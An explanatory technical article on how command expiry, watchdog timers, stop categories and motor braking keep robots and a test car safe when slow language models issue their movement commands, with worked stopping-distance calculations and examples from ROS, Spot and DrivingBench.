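# Command expiry, watchdog timers and automatic braking in machines commanded by AI models

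## Why a moving machine needs commands that expire

Command expiry is a safety technique for machines that take commands from a slow or unreliable controller. Each command carries a time limit. If the limit passes without a valid replacement, the machine performs a fallback manoeuvre, usually braking but sometimes hovering or pulling over. A watchdog timer is a similar technique, a countdown that triggers a set response unless a regular signal resets it in time. Both matter more now that developers connect language models to robots and vehicles, because a language model often takes several seconds to choose its next command and the machine may keep moving meanwhile. Expiry limits how long a machine can act on an old command, but it does not by itself determine how far the machine travels in that time or whether it stops somewhere safe.

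A command that expires can still carry a robot too far, as an incident at Anthropic showed in August 2025. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, had split into two teams and were trying to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, while the other team sat at a table less than five metres away. The organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off before it hit anyone.

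Anthropic attributes the near miss to a human arithmetic error, although Claude had written most of the team's control program. Slow inference was not the cause, because the team had given the command itself. The command had a five-second limit, but at that speed the robot would have reached the table before the limit expired. A time limit reliably keeps a machine within a safe distance only if whoever sets it accounts for the machine's speed and the free space ahead.

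In June 2026, Phase Two of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same tasks without human help, though a researcher still approved its commands. It finished the tasks that people had completed, and was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team. It still failed to fetch the ball, which requires quickly perceiving what the last command did and correcting for it in the next.

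### From the model to the motor

A command passes through several layers before it moves a leg or a wheel. The model reads a request, perhaps with camera images or sensor values, and outputs a command such as "forward at 30% speed". A harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, sends the command to the machine, often over a network. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose models drive a Toyota Corolla through a harness that runs on a laptop and connects to the car through a phone hotspot. A controller on the machine turns the command into targets for the joints, wheels or steering, and the motors follow those targets.

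The lower layers work in milliseconds. In *Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of walking robots, a desktop computer controls the robot dog Spot over an Ethernet cable, computing new joint targets about 55 times a second with an end-to-end delay of 2 to 5 ms. *LoComposition* (2026) uses a similar setup for another robot dog, the Unitree Go2, which walks under a constant command of 1 m/s. A learned policy computes joint positions 50 times a second, and a lower loop resends the latest target to the robot 500 times a second.

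That repetition is why commands must expire. Neither experiment had a language model in charge, but suppose one took five seconds to revise the Go2's walking speed. In that time the policy would compute 250 actions and the loop would send 2,500 targets, all based on the old speed. Every lower layer would be working correctly, yet the robot would keep walking towards whatever had moved into its path since the model's last observation. Such a command is stale, meaning that the machine is still executing it although the scene has changed.

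The model itself is hundreds or thousands of times slower than these loops. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) measured this delay with a benchmark from Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, in which a language model controls a humanoid robot's skills. An operator gives 100 commands in a session, and before any movement the model must query the camera status, the distance to the nearest person and the battery level. The researchers timed each turn from the end of the previous one, so the figures include every tool call and any wait caused by the provider's rate limits. They ran five sessions with the full conversation history and five with a shortened one.

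| Model | Median, full history | 95th percentile, full history | Median, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (cloud) | 4.4 s | 13.0 s | 3.7 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (cloud) | 4.9 s | 9.9 s | 4.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (cloud) | 5.9 s | 8.5 s | 4.5 s |
| qwen3:8b (local, one graphics card) | 1.26 s | 1.66 s | 1.81 s |

The 95th percentile of response time matters at least as much as the median when choosing a time limit. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest median of the cloud models but also the highest 95th percentile. About one turn in twenty, or roughly five per session, took longer than 13 seconds. The local model, which didn't depend on a network, was faster and far more consistent. It was also by far the worst at obeying the safety rules, with 156 violations across its five full-history sessions, compared with none for Gemini.

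Latency also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as caching. The harness resends the whole conversation with every request, and providers can cache the parts that do not change. In an earlier Claude run without caching, the median turn took 48.3 seconds, and the wait grew from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85.0 seconds late in it. A time limit that suited the first ten commands would have been far too short by the ninetieth.

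These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and the timed sessions used text commands and synthetic sensor readings, with no robot in motion. Larger models that reason at length may well take longer, and newer serving hardware may shorten the times, so the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Bajrami and colleagues compare them with the 500 ms that their benchmark allows for stopping after the camera disconnects, and conclude that even the fastest model is an order of magnitude too slow. That is about right for the cloud models but overstated for the local one, which took two and a half times the limit. Both kinds are still too slow, which supports the paper's recommendation that deterministic monitors on the robot handle rules that need a reaction within a fraction of a second.

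### Three clocks

The simplest way to time a command is to attach a duration to it. In *Velocity Control*, documentation from FFTAI, the maker of the Fourier humanoid robots, a command consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed, a turning rate and a duration, which defaults to one second. When the duration ends, the robot decelerates to a stop. The car in DrivingBench likewise brakes when a command's duration ends. For direct control of Spot's joints, Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* requires an end time in every command to prevent "runaway commands". More generally, the company's *Robot Services* advises programmers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the program fails.

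When a command's duration runs out, the motion ends, whether the program has crashed, the network has dropped out, or the model is still computing its next command. A working but slow model therefore causes the same stops as a crashed one. With the Fourier default of one second, most commands from any model in the Fraunhofer benchmark would expire before they were replaced, and the robot would walk for a second and then wait. A duration of five seconds would let Claude Haiku 4.5 replace about half of its commands in time, but it would also let a robot moving at 1 m/s travel five metres on an unrevised command.

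If the harness resends the model's last command every half second or so, the robot moves smoothly and still stops if the harness crashes. But expiry no longer protects against a slow or stuck model, because the harness keeps renewing the command without checking the scene. The advice to resend short commands is sound when the sender makes a fresh decision each time.

It also matters when the countdown starts. If a five-second limit starts when the command arrives, a command that spent three seconds in transit can still run for the full five. An end time sent as a timestamp avoids this, because a late command arrives with less time left, or none. The sender's and robot's clocks must then agree, and Boston Dynamics has clients synchronise their clocks with Spot before they command it.

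A watchdog timer checks whether the controlling computer is still responding. The computer sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and each valid heartbeat restarts the timer. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* does this for Spot. One or more outside computers register with the robot, each with its own timeout, and must keep checking in. The robot sends a number as a challenge, and the computer must return it with every bit flipped. A wrong answer does not restart the timer, so a frozen program that repeats an old message fails the check. If a computer does not check in before its timeout, Spot turns off motor power.

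This catches crashed programs and broken links whatever command is running, and even when none is. However, a long timeout weakens the protection. Boston Dynamics accepts timeouts of up to 65,530 seconds, a little over 18 hours, for the connection that the robot's firmware checks. Since version 3.3 of the software, a client can also operate Spot without the service.

A heartbeat also doesn't show that the model can still finish a decision. In an early session of the Fraunhofer benchmark, with the camera disconnected and a person nearby, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the robot's stop function hundreds of times without finishing its turn, and the robot became unresponsive. A harness in that state is still running, and a separate process on the same computer could answer every challenge on time. The researchers then capped tool calls at 20 per turn. The cap still took effect on 21 turns, most of them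 in two of the five Gemini sessions with shortened histories. The researchers concluded that a watchdog should work independently of the model's own loop. It would also have to check for progress, such as a finished decision, because a looping model still produces plenty of activity.

The most demanding time limit is a deadline that the robot calculates from its surroundings. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026), the robot uses its clearance to walls and the predicted paths of pedestrians to find the latest moment at which it can start braking and still keep clear of them. It brakes at that moment whether or not the model has answered. The limit is therefore long in an empty hall and short when someone is about to cross the robot's path. The deadline does not account for people the sensors miss or movements the predictions do not cover. It also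 cannot show that a robot moving safely is heading for the wrong room.

Project Fetch illustrates the difference between these time limits. The walk command had a duration, but it was too long for the room. A watchdog timer would not have stopped the robot, because the team's computer was still connected and working. Only a deadline based on clearance would have stopped the robot before it reached the table, provided that its sensors had detected the table.

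Some designers object to any hard limit. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) pairs a slow vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, with a fast planner, and gradually reduces the weight of the model's advice as the advice ages. The weight is exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the age of the advice and τ is a time constant, set to 3 seconds in one experiment. At that setting, advice keeps 37% of its original weight after three seconds and 14% after six. The reason given is that network delays have a heavy tail, meaning that a few are far longer than is typical, and a hard threshold could switch the advice from fully trusted to ignored at the worst moment.

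The evidence for discounting old advice is modest. In the simulation, with a two-second delay, the robot did slightly better without the discount, because the simulated model never changed its advice and its old advice was never wrong. The case for discounting rests on real scenes, where old advice can become harmful. Discounting suits only machines with a second planner that can drive competently alone. If the model's command is the only one, giving it a smaller weight has no clear meaning, and the machine still needs a way to be stopped.

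### How far the machine travels

A short formula gives the distance a machine covers if it accepts a command and no replacement ever comes:

d = v(T + t_b) + v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance in metres the machine travels between accepting the command and stopping, v is its speed in metres per second, T is the command duration in seconds, t_b is the delay in seconds between expiry and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The machine travels vT while the command is valid and a further v·t_b before the brakes take hold. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the last term, v²/(2a). The stopping distance is the part after expiry, v·t_b + v²/(2a).

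The command from Project Fetch had v = 1 m/s and T = 5 s. For illustration, suppose the brakes take hold after 0.1 s and slow the robot at a steady 2 m/s², though neither value was measured on that robot. The robot would then travel 5 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 5.35 m before stopping, so even a table exactly five metres away would have been too close.

If the speed doubles to 2 m/s and nothing else changes, the distance becomes 10 + 0.2 + 1 = 11.2 m, more than twice as far. The first two parts double with the speed, but the braking part quadruples because it depends on the square of the speed.

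The formula is more useful when rearranged to give the longest command duration that a given space allows. If L is the free distance ahead, T can be at most (L − v²/(2a))/v − t_b. With four metres free and the same brakes, a command can last up to 3.65 s for a robot moving at 1 m/s, but only 1.4 s at 2 m/s. With gentler braking of 0.5 m/s², the limit at 1 m/s falls to 2.9 s, and at 2 m/s no duration is permissible because braking alone uses up the four metres. A harness that limits command duration should therefore also limit speed, because no time limit can help a machine that is already going too fast to stop in the space it has.

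These calculations assume that the machine is already at full speed when it accepts the command, moves in a straight line, and slows at a constant rate on a level floor. A robot that starts from rest travels somewhat less far. A wet floor or a downhill slope reduces a and increases the last term, which is the more serious error because the real distance is then longer than the calculated one.

The formula also omits the blind distance, which is how far the machine travels between the last observation its controller used and the next command taking effect. If the machine is still moving on a previous command during that time, it uses up part of the space the model saw. At 1 m/s, a wait of 4.9 seconds, the median turn for Claude Haiku 4.5, gives a blind distance of 4.9 m. With the earlier 5.35 m added, the image the model used would have to show more than ten metres of clear floor. Expiry of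 the previous command limits the blind distance, because the robot travels no further once it has stopped.

### Kinds of stop

How quickly a machine slows after a command expires, and whether it then stays still, depends largely on what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop on this basis. Universal Robots' *Glossary* and *Stop Categories* pages explain them for the company's robot arms.

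A category 0 stop removes power immediately. In this uncontrolled stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under power, the arm stays on its path, and the power turns off once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop uses the same controlled braking but leaves the power on afterwards so that the motors can hold the position.

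Removing power takes away both the force driving the machine and the motors' ability to slow it down, so the machine coasts unless a mechanical brake engages. The stop with the lower number is therefore not always the shorter or safer one. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* for its drive equipment warns that a coasting machine can cause death or serious injury, and tells operators to keep everyone out of the zone of operation until the machine has finished coasting down.

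The fallbacks described above fit these categories only loosely, because a timeout in ordinary software is not a certified safety stop. The Fourier humanoid's deceleration at the end of a command is closest to category 2. Spot's watchdog service gives a client two options. One cuts power immediately, which resembles category 0. With the other, the robot tries to stop and sit down before power is cut, which resembles category 1.

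Category 0 assumes that removing a machine's power puts it in a safe state, the condition it is meant to reach after a fault. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), engineers at Siemens, call this the fail-passive assumption in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They say it holds for machines such as fixed industrial arms and automated guided vehicles, but not for a walking humanoid, which falls over when it loses power.

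A fail-passive design is attractive because few parts have to work. In the Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cut the power to the machine, so no software has to choose a manoeuvre and no motor has to carry it out. Engineers can estimate the chance of a dangerous failure from the number of cycles such switches survive, and an assessor can certify the result. A controlled stop is more complicated because the controller, the drives and the power supply must all work for a few moments longer, possibly just after one of them has failed.

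A fail-passive machine still needs time and distance to stop, so the distance formula also applies to it, with the deceleration *a* set by friction and mechanical brakes. Whether a wheeled robot is fail-passive depends on those brakes, because without them it can keep rolling after its motors lose power, and on a ramp it may not stop at all.

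## Wheeled robots: timeouts in the control software and braking in the motors

A small wheeled robot can have one timeout in the software that computes its wheel speeds and another in the electronics that drive its motors. On many research robots, this software is ROS 2, the second generation of the open-source Robot Operating System. Its programs exchange messages over named channels called topics, and velocity commands usually travel on one called cmd_vel. A language model can publish to this topic through a tool server, the part of the harness that offers the model functions to call and passes the resulting messages to the robot.

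### Half a second to send another command

Many of these robots steer by turning their left and right wheels at different speeds, and ROS 2 has a standard controller for them. ROS's *diff_drive_controller* documents a setting, cmd_vel_timeout, for the age at which the controller treats a command as stale, which is 0.5 seconds by default. The controller replaces a stale command with a speed of zero, according to ROS's *Changelog for package diff_drive_controller* (2025), and the target stays at zero until a fresh command arrives.

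A robot moving at 1 m/s therefore travels half a metre after its last command before it starts to brake. The controller can limit deceleration, but the limit is off by default, so the wheels' target speed drops to zero immediately. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², braking from 1 m/s takes another metre, twice the distance travelled during the timeout. In *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi* (2026), a discussion on a ROS forum, one participant points out that an instant stop is unsafe for many robots. The original poster agrees that a 500 kg vehicle needs a controlled ramp, but says a 1 kg test robot can take an immediate zero.

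The thread is mainly about what its author calls ghost commands. Bad Wi-Fi delays a velocity command, and the robot carries it out late, even though the robot has moved since the command was sent. One of the ROS 2 controller's developers explains in the thread that the controller guards against this by dropping any command whose timestamp is older than the timeout. In November 2023, the developers removed the option of sending commands without timestamps. The older Humble release of ROS still has a setting for whether to measure a command's age from its timestamp.

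If the tool server stamps a language model's command when sending it, the command looks new even if the model took ten seconds to choose it. Another participant in the thread proposes a stricter method for robots that people drive remotely. The robot attaches its own clock time to each video frame, and the operator's device sends that time back with the command. The robot ignores any command based on a frame more than about 500 ms old. Because this method uses only the robot's clock, the two machines don't need to agree on the time.

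The same method works for a model if each command includes the time of the camera image that the model used. But the 500 ms limit is too short for a model that takes several seconds to decide, because the robot would reject practically every command. The designer has to let the robot accept older commands and make it drive more slowly to compensate.

### What resets the timer

Velocity commands reset the ROS controller's timer, so it needs no separate heartbeat. A program has to keep sending these commands to keep the robot moving.

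Mecademic, a maker of small industrial robot arms, separates the heartbeat, a repeated signal that the controlling program is still running, from the motion commands. Mecademic's *ConnectionWatchdog* describes a command that starts a countdown on the arm. If the program does not send the command again before the countdown ends, the arm stops moving and reports a safety stop. The arm can therefore carry out one long movement without interruption while the program resends the command at short intervals. Mecademic intends this to catch frozen programs as well as network failures.

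The program can set any timeout from one millisecond to about 50 days, and a value of zero cancels the watchdog, so the protection depends on choosing a sensible value. If the program never starts the watchdog, the arm still monitors the network connection while it moves, but it can take several seconds to detect a lost connection. A frozen program may leave the connection open, in which case this monitoring does not detect the freeze.

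Motor controllers have similar timers. ODrive makes controllers for the brushless motors in many hobby and research robots. According to its manual, quoted in the ODrive forum thread *Communication Watchdog*, a timeout of zero disables the watchdog, and any positive value stops the motor if the watchdog isn't reset within that many seconds. A program can reset it with a dedicated function, and according to a reply in another thread, *Watchdog Not Updating Via Can Bus*, any valid message to that motor's axis also resets it. If so, a program that only requests status readings might keep a motor turning at its last commanded speed.

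The controllers also differ in how they recover after a command expires. The ROS controller moves the wheels again as soon as it receives a fresh command. One ODrive user reports in *Watchdog Timer Reset after Trigger* that feeding the watchdog again did not bring the motors back, and that the controller needed a reboot. The user found this a nuisance, but it can be safer when the sender is slow. A model's reply may arrive seconds after the robot has timed out and stopped, and a robot that restarts on any new command would then act on a stale one. A less disruptive rule would let the robot resume only on a command that the model chose from an image taken after the stop.

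### How a current bridge sends commands

*ROS MCP Server* is an open-source tool server that connects models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini to ROS robots through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models tools. Version 3.1.2 was released in September 2026. Its developers advertise that the robot's own code needs no changes, so commands expire only under whatever timeouts the robot already had.

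*Topic tools for ROS MCP*, source code from early 2026, gives the model two functions for publishing a velocity. One sends a single message. The other takes a list of messages and a list of durations, and after sending each message it waits for the stated time before sending the next. Neither function repeats a message or adds a stop at the end. The example in the code sends a speed of 1 m/s with a duration of one second, followed by a speed of zero.

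On a robot with the default ROS timeout, a movement like this would last about half the time set in the model's command. The controller would treat the message as stale after 0.5 seconds and stop the wheels while the tool server was still waiting.

A robot with no timeout may travel too far instead. After sending each message, the function waits up to one second for an error report before starting the requested wait. It may therefore send the zero-velocity message two seconds after the start command, and the robot could travel two metres instead of one. If the model omits the zero-velocity message, the robot keeps going. If the message fails to send, the function still returns "success" and puts the failure in a separate list of errors, which the model might overlook. The duration only sets a pause between messages, because nothing on the robot ends the motion when that time runs out.

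A smaller project, kakimochi's *ros2-mcp-server* (2025), offers a function that takes a velocity and a duration, moves the robot for that time and then stops it. The server sends the stop command, so the model doesn't have to. If the server crashes during a movement, though, only a timeout on the robot will end it. Hack Club's *Add Teleop and Autonomy*, a tutorial for building a small robot, uses both stop commands and a motor watchdog. The program publishes zero velocity between movements, after the last one and when the user interrupts it, and the watchdog serves as a backup.

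Another option is to have the model request destinations instead of velocities. With *Nav2 MCP Server*, the model sends a destination to Nav2, the ROS navigation software, which plans the route and streams velocities to the wheels. The half-second timeout then protects against a failure of Nav2, which, unlike the model, updates its commands many times a second. If the model is slow, the robot waits for its next destination instead of driving too far. A destination can also become stale, for example if someone parks a trolley on it. A participant in the ghost-command thread who drove robots over Wi-Fi similarly replaced velocity commands with relative positions, because velocity control had been unreliable.

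### When the server repeats the last command

A robot that moves for half a second and then waits five seconds is not much use, so developers have a reason to repeat the model's last command. Repeating commands is normal practice in robotics. ROS's keyboard driving program can do it for robots that need constant updates, which is reasonable because the person at the keyboard is presumably watching the robot.

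Suppose the tool server resends a speed command of 0.3 m/s ten times a second, with a new timestamp on each copy, and the model then stalls. Each copy resets the controller's timer after about a tenth of a second, so the timeout never triggers. After a minute, the robot has travelled 18 metres on one decision by the model. The timeout has worked correctly, but it only checks whether the server is running.

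Shortening the timeout doesn't help, because the copies keep arriving on time. A guard program by the ghost-command thread's author sits in front of the wheel controller, compares recent commands with the robot's measured motion, and cuts the motion when the two disagree. At its default rate it reacts in about 50 ms. It may well catch bursts of delayed commands, although the demonstration uses artificial network faults and a simulated robot body. It would probably miss a stalled model, because if the wheels follow a steady command exactly, the command and the motion still agree.

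The remedy is to keep the short timeout for the server and give the model's command its own expiry, which repeating the command cannot extend.

1. The robot records its own clock time with each camera image. The tool server attaches to each command the time of the image that the model used.
2. The server resends the command ten times a second, always with the original image time.
3. A small program on the robot, the gate, checks every copy. While the image is less than eight seconds old, the gate passes the speed to the wheel controller with a fresh stamp. After that it sends zero.
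4. The wheel controller keeps its 0.5-second timeout and stops the wheels if messages from the gate cease. The gate forwards a copy only when one arrives, so a dead server has the same effect as a dead gate.

Step 3 gives the command a fresh stamp because the wheel controller would reject one stamped with the time of a five-second-old image. Later components then can't detect the command's real age, so the gate has to check it first. The server cannot renew the command by resending it, because resending does not change the image time. A bug could still attach a newer image's time to an old decision, so the code that pairs decisions with image times should be short and separate from the code that repeats commands.

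Suppose the robot moves at 0.2 m/s and the model takes five seconds per decision. A command based on an image from time 0 reaches the robot at 5 s and can run until 8 s. The table shows how the two limits work together if something fails at 6 s, leaving out the stopping distance.

| Failure at 6 s | What stops the robot | Zero speed from | Distance on this command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server crashes or network drops out | Wheel controller's timeout | 6.5 s | 0.3 m |
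| Gate crashes | Wheel controller's timeout | 6.5 s | 0.3 m |
| Model stalls | Expiry in the gate | 8 s | 0.6 m |
| Model stalls, and there is no gate | Nothing | Never | 12 m a minute |

When everything works, the model receives a new image at 5 s and its next command arrives at 10 s, so the robot stands still for two seconds in every five. Raising the expiry to ten seconds would remove the pauses. But the robot could then travel 2 m instead of 1.2 m between an image and the expiry of the command based on it, so the image would have to show 0.8 m more clear floor.

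ROS's *Class RepeatMessagesNodelet* documents a ready-made repeater for ROS 1 that can stop resending a message once its timestamp passes a maximum age or once it has sent a maximum number of copies. Neither limit has a default value, so if a developer sets neither, the repeater keeps resending indefinitely.

### What the motors do when commands stop

When the ROS controller times out, it sends the motors a target speed of zero, and they normally brake under power to reach it. If the computer running the controller crashes, no target arrives, and the motor controller's own timeout determines what the wheels do.

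The simplest response to a timeout is to let the wheels coast. ODrive's watchdog puts the motor into an idle state, in which the controller stops driving current through it and only friction slows the wheels.

The controller can also brake electrically by connecting the motor's windings together. A turning motor acts as a generator, and when the windings are joined, its voltage drives a current that opposes the rotation. As the wheel slows, the voltage falls and the braking weakens, reaching zero at standstill. IQ Motion, which makes motors with built-in controllers, lets the user choose what the motor does at timeout: coast, move to a stowed position, or be driven at 0 volts, which has the same effect as joining the windings. The user also chooses whether the motor coasts or brakes afterwards.

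VESC, an open-source motor controller popular in electric skateboards, has a setting called Timeout Brake Current. It fixes the braking current in amps, so the braking force stays roughly constant over a range of speeds. Cuprani, in *Timeout Brake Current [Fail Save]*, asks on the project's forum which value would stop a skateboard well without throwing the rider off. The same question applies to a robot carrying a tall load. In *Throttle issue with GT2B*, a thread among skateboard builders, one user thinks the default is zero, which would mean no braking when the signal is lost. This is only a hobbyist's recollection, so anyone who fits such a controller to a robot should check the setting, which is easy to do, before relying on the timeout.

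None of these responses reliably keeps a stopped wheel in place. A controller can hold the wheel under power by measuring any rotation and driving the motor to counter it. This resembles a category 2 stop and works only while the battery, sensor and controller do. A mechanical brake applied by springs and released by electric power needs none of these to hold the wheel, so it still works when the power fails.

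### The same robot on a ramp

On a level floor the choice between these responses mainly affects the stopping distance. On a slope it determines whether the robot stops at all. Consider a 20 kg robot on a 5° slope, roughly as steep as a wheelchair ramp. The values here are assumptions for illustration. The force pulling the robot downhill is its weight multiplied by the sine of the angle:

20 × 9.81 × sin 5° ≈ 17.1 N

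If the motors coast, only rolling resistance opposes this force. With a rolling-resistance coefficient of 0.02, the resistance is 0.02 × 20 × 9.81 × cos 5° ≈ 3.9 N. The remaining 13.2 N accelerates the robot at 13.2/20 ≈ 0.66 m/s². Starting from rest, it rolls three metres in about three seconds and reaches √(2 × 0.66 × 3) ≈ 2 m/s. With this coefficient, the robot keeps rolling on any slope steeper than about 1.1°.

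Suppose the windings are joined and produce a braking force of 100 N for every metre per second of speed. The robot speeds up until the braking force equals the downhill pull, which happens at 17.1/100 ≈ 0.17 m/s, or about 10 metres a minute. Rolling resistance lowers this to about 0.13 m/s, or 8 metres a minute. Stronger braking makes the robot creep more slowly but never stops it, because the braking force falls to zero at standstill.

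A fixed braking force can stop the robot if it exceeds the 13.2 N pulling the other way, so a brake current that produces 10 N at the wheels would not be enough.

| Response at expiry | Level floor, from 1 m/s | 5° slope, from rest |
|---|---|---|
| Coasting | Stops after about 2.5 m | Reaches about 2 m/s after 3 m |
| Constant braking force of 10 N | Stops after about 0.7 m | Reaches about 1 m/s after 3 m |
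| Braking of 100 N per m/s | Stops within 0.2 m | Creeps at 0.13 to 0.17 m/s |

In a test on a level floor, the speed-proportional brake would therefore seem excellent, and even coasting might seem acceptable in a large room. Real robots may do better than these figures, because friction in a high-ratio gearbox can hold a small robot without a brake. A useful check is to put the robot on the steepest ramp it will use and disconnect its computer.

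A watchdog can set a stationary robot moving. Suppose the model's command has expired on the ramp, and the wheel controller is holding the wheels at zero speed under power. If the robot's computer then crashes, an ODrive-style watchdog expires and puts the motors into idle, and the robot starts to roll even though both timeouts have worked as documented.

On a ramp, only a powered hold or a mechanical brake keeps the robot still, and the powered hold fails if the power is lost. The safer sequence is to brake to a standstill under power, apply the mechanical brake, and then release the motors. The brake must also engage if the power is lost before the wheels have stopped, which depends on a setting. Kollmorgen's *MOTOR.TBRAKETO*, from the manual of an industrial motor drive, explains that after a drive is disabled, its brake normally does not engage until the speed has fallen below a threshold.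 On a slope, a coasting machine speeds up instead, so the brake might never engage. Kollmorgen provides a timer that applies the brake after a set time whatever the speed, and mentions vertical axes as a case for using it. In newer versions of the drive's software, the timer is off by default.

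## A car driven by language models

In DrivingBench, a benchmark from September 2026, four general-purpose models tried to drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla round a 127 m course of cones in an empty car park. The model set a time limit with each command, from five seconds to a minute, whereas the default ROS controller has a limit fixed by its developers and stops a robot half a second after commands cease. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. Ramabadran and colleagues designed the task this way so that each model's delay would count towards its result.

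### Three tools and a time limit

A small computer on the windscreen, the comma four, connects to the car's internal network and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. It runs a modified version of openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai. In DrivingBench, openpilot only carries out the language model's commands and does not choose the route.

The model has three tools. It calls observe to get two camera images, the car's speed and steering, and the time left on the current command. It calls set_motion to choose a direction, a steering percentage, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 m/s and a duration between 5 and 60 seconds. It calls stop_now to make the car brake immediately.

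A new command replaces the running one as soon as the harness accepts it. If no new command arrives before the current command's duration ends, the car brakes. The duration counts from acceptance, so it includes the time the car needs to pull away. At the start of each attempt, the safety driver had to press a button before openpilot would leave standstill, and the car began to move a median of 3.0 seconds after the first command. A ten-second command at the start therefore gave about seven seconds of driving.

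Multiplying speed by duration gives the distance that one command permits before the car starts to brake:

| Requested speed | 5 s | 10 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m | 30 m |
| 1 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 60 m |
| 3.5 m/s | 17.5 m | 35 m | 210 m |

The shortest, slowest command moves the car about half its own length, while the longest, fastest one lets it travel 83 m more than the whole course. Braking then adds v²/(2a), the last term of the distance formula. At an assumed deceleration of 2 m/s², this is 6 cm from the lowest speed and 3.1 m from the highest.

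The separate limits on speed and duration therefore do little to keep the car on the course. A limit on how far the car can travel on one command would be tighter. Ramabadran and colleagues show the last command from one failed attempt by each model, and these four commands allowed the car to travel between 7 and 14.4 m. A 15 m cap would have ruled out the 210 m command, but it would have allowed these four and so would not have prevented those failures.

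To keep the car moving, a model has to make each command last until it sends the next one. Between commands, it normally calls observe to check what the car is doing, then decides what to send next. Five seconds is too short for this, since even GPT-6 Astra, the quickest of the four models, typically sent commands 10 to 12 seconds apart.

### When the harness rejects a command

If the harness rejects a replacement command, the old one keeps running. Suppose the car is moving at 1 m/s on a 20-second command and the latest image shows a kerb ahead. The model sends a hard right turn but sets the speed to 4 m/s by mistake. The harness rejects the whole command because of the speed, so the steering doesn't change and the car continues towards the kerb. If the model takes five seconds to send a corrected command, the car travels another five metres.

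Braking after every rejection would avoid this, but then a harmless error would stop the car. The developers chose to make rejections rare, so the harness reduces most excessive values to what the car can do and rejects only speeds above the ceiling. Those rejections are the one dangerous case left. The harness could remove it by reducing these speeds too, or by braking if an impossible speed seems to indicate that the model is malfunctioning.

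A lost connection creates a similar problem, because the model may have no confirmation that its command arrived. The prompt advises the models to observe before retrying. If the first command did arrive, a second copy would restart its duration and let the car travel further on the same decision.

The stop_now tool takes no speed or steering value, so a model can't trigger a rejection by choosing a bad one. But it is no faster than the other tools. At Astra's median delay of 4.9 seconds, a car moving at 1.5 m/s travels 7.4 m before the stop command arrives. This is too slow for an emergency, but the tool is useful for parking, and Astra used it to park at the end of its successful attempt.

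### The protections around the model

Throughout the trial, a safety driver sat behind the wheel with a foot over the brake, and braked when the car left the course or was about to hit something. The harness also disarmed the system if the measured speed stayed above 6 m/s for half a second, enough time for the car to travel three metres. This cut-off never triggered, because the measured speed stayed below 3 m/s.

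openpilot has protections of its own, and Ramabadran and colleagues kept its engagement and fault checks active. In its *Safety* documentation, comma.ai sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also not change its path too quickly for the driver to react, so openpilot limits how strongly it can act on the controls. At the steering limit, it needs 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways.

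The panda, an interface board that connects openpilot to the car's network, enforces the driver's right to take over. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog, explains that the board records whether openpilot may send control messages. Turning on cruise control grants permission, and cancelling it withdraws permission. Pressing the brake pedal must always withdraw permission at once. Braking therefore slows the car directly and also blocks the model's commands. Because the board runs its own firmware, the block should work even if openpilot has frozen. The board starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until other software selects a safety mode, according to the documentation of opendbc, the project that contains the safety firmware.

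comma.ai calls openpilot a "failsafe passive" system, but that does not make the car fail-passive in the sense used earlier. Blocking openpilot's messages takes away its ability to accelerate, but also its ability to brake, so the car presumably rolls on until the driver acts. The arrangement relies on an alert person in the driver's seat, as *Safety* makes clear.

*Safety* does not mention a heartbeat between openpilot and the board. One would be useful here because the program that carries out the model's commands runs on the windscreen computer. If that program also counts down each command's duration, commands still expire when the laptop crashes or the phone connection drops, which are probably the most common failures. If the windscreen computer froze, commands would not expire, and only the driver or a watchdog on the board could stop the car.

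### Why the developers gave up paths

In earlier versions of the harness, the model sent a path. It could mark points on the camera image, give points in metres or join curved segments. The harness then steered the car along the path and braked at the end.

A path has the clear advantage of ending at a fixed place. An eight-metre path ends at the same point whatever the car's speed, but a car told to drive at 1 m/s for eight seconds can travel much further than eight metres if it goes too fast.

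The model plans its path from an image, and the car has moved by the time the path arrives. In one development run, the car travelled 2.4 m while the model was planning. The harness then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path. The developers tried moving each path to the car's current position, which ended these rejections but hid the delay from the model. A turn planned to start beside a cone would presumably have started a couple of metres past it.

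Keeping the car moving was also difficult. The controller needed a valid plan at every moment, and to replace a path before it ran out, the model's side of the system had to express the rest of the old route from the car's new position. Ramabadran and colleagues ran a test with repeated 400 ms delays in sending plans to the controller, each long enough for the plan to expire. The controller had no valid plan for 2.7% of its control ticks, the regular moments at which it updates its outputs. That is about 1.6 seconds per minute of driving.

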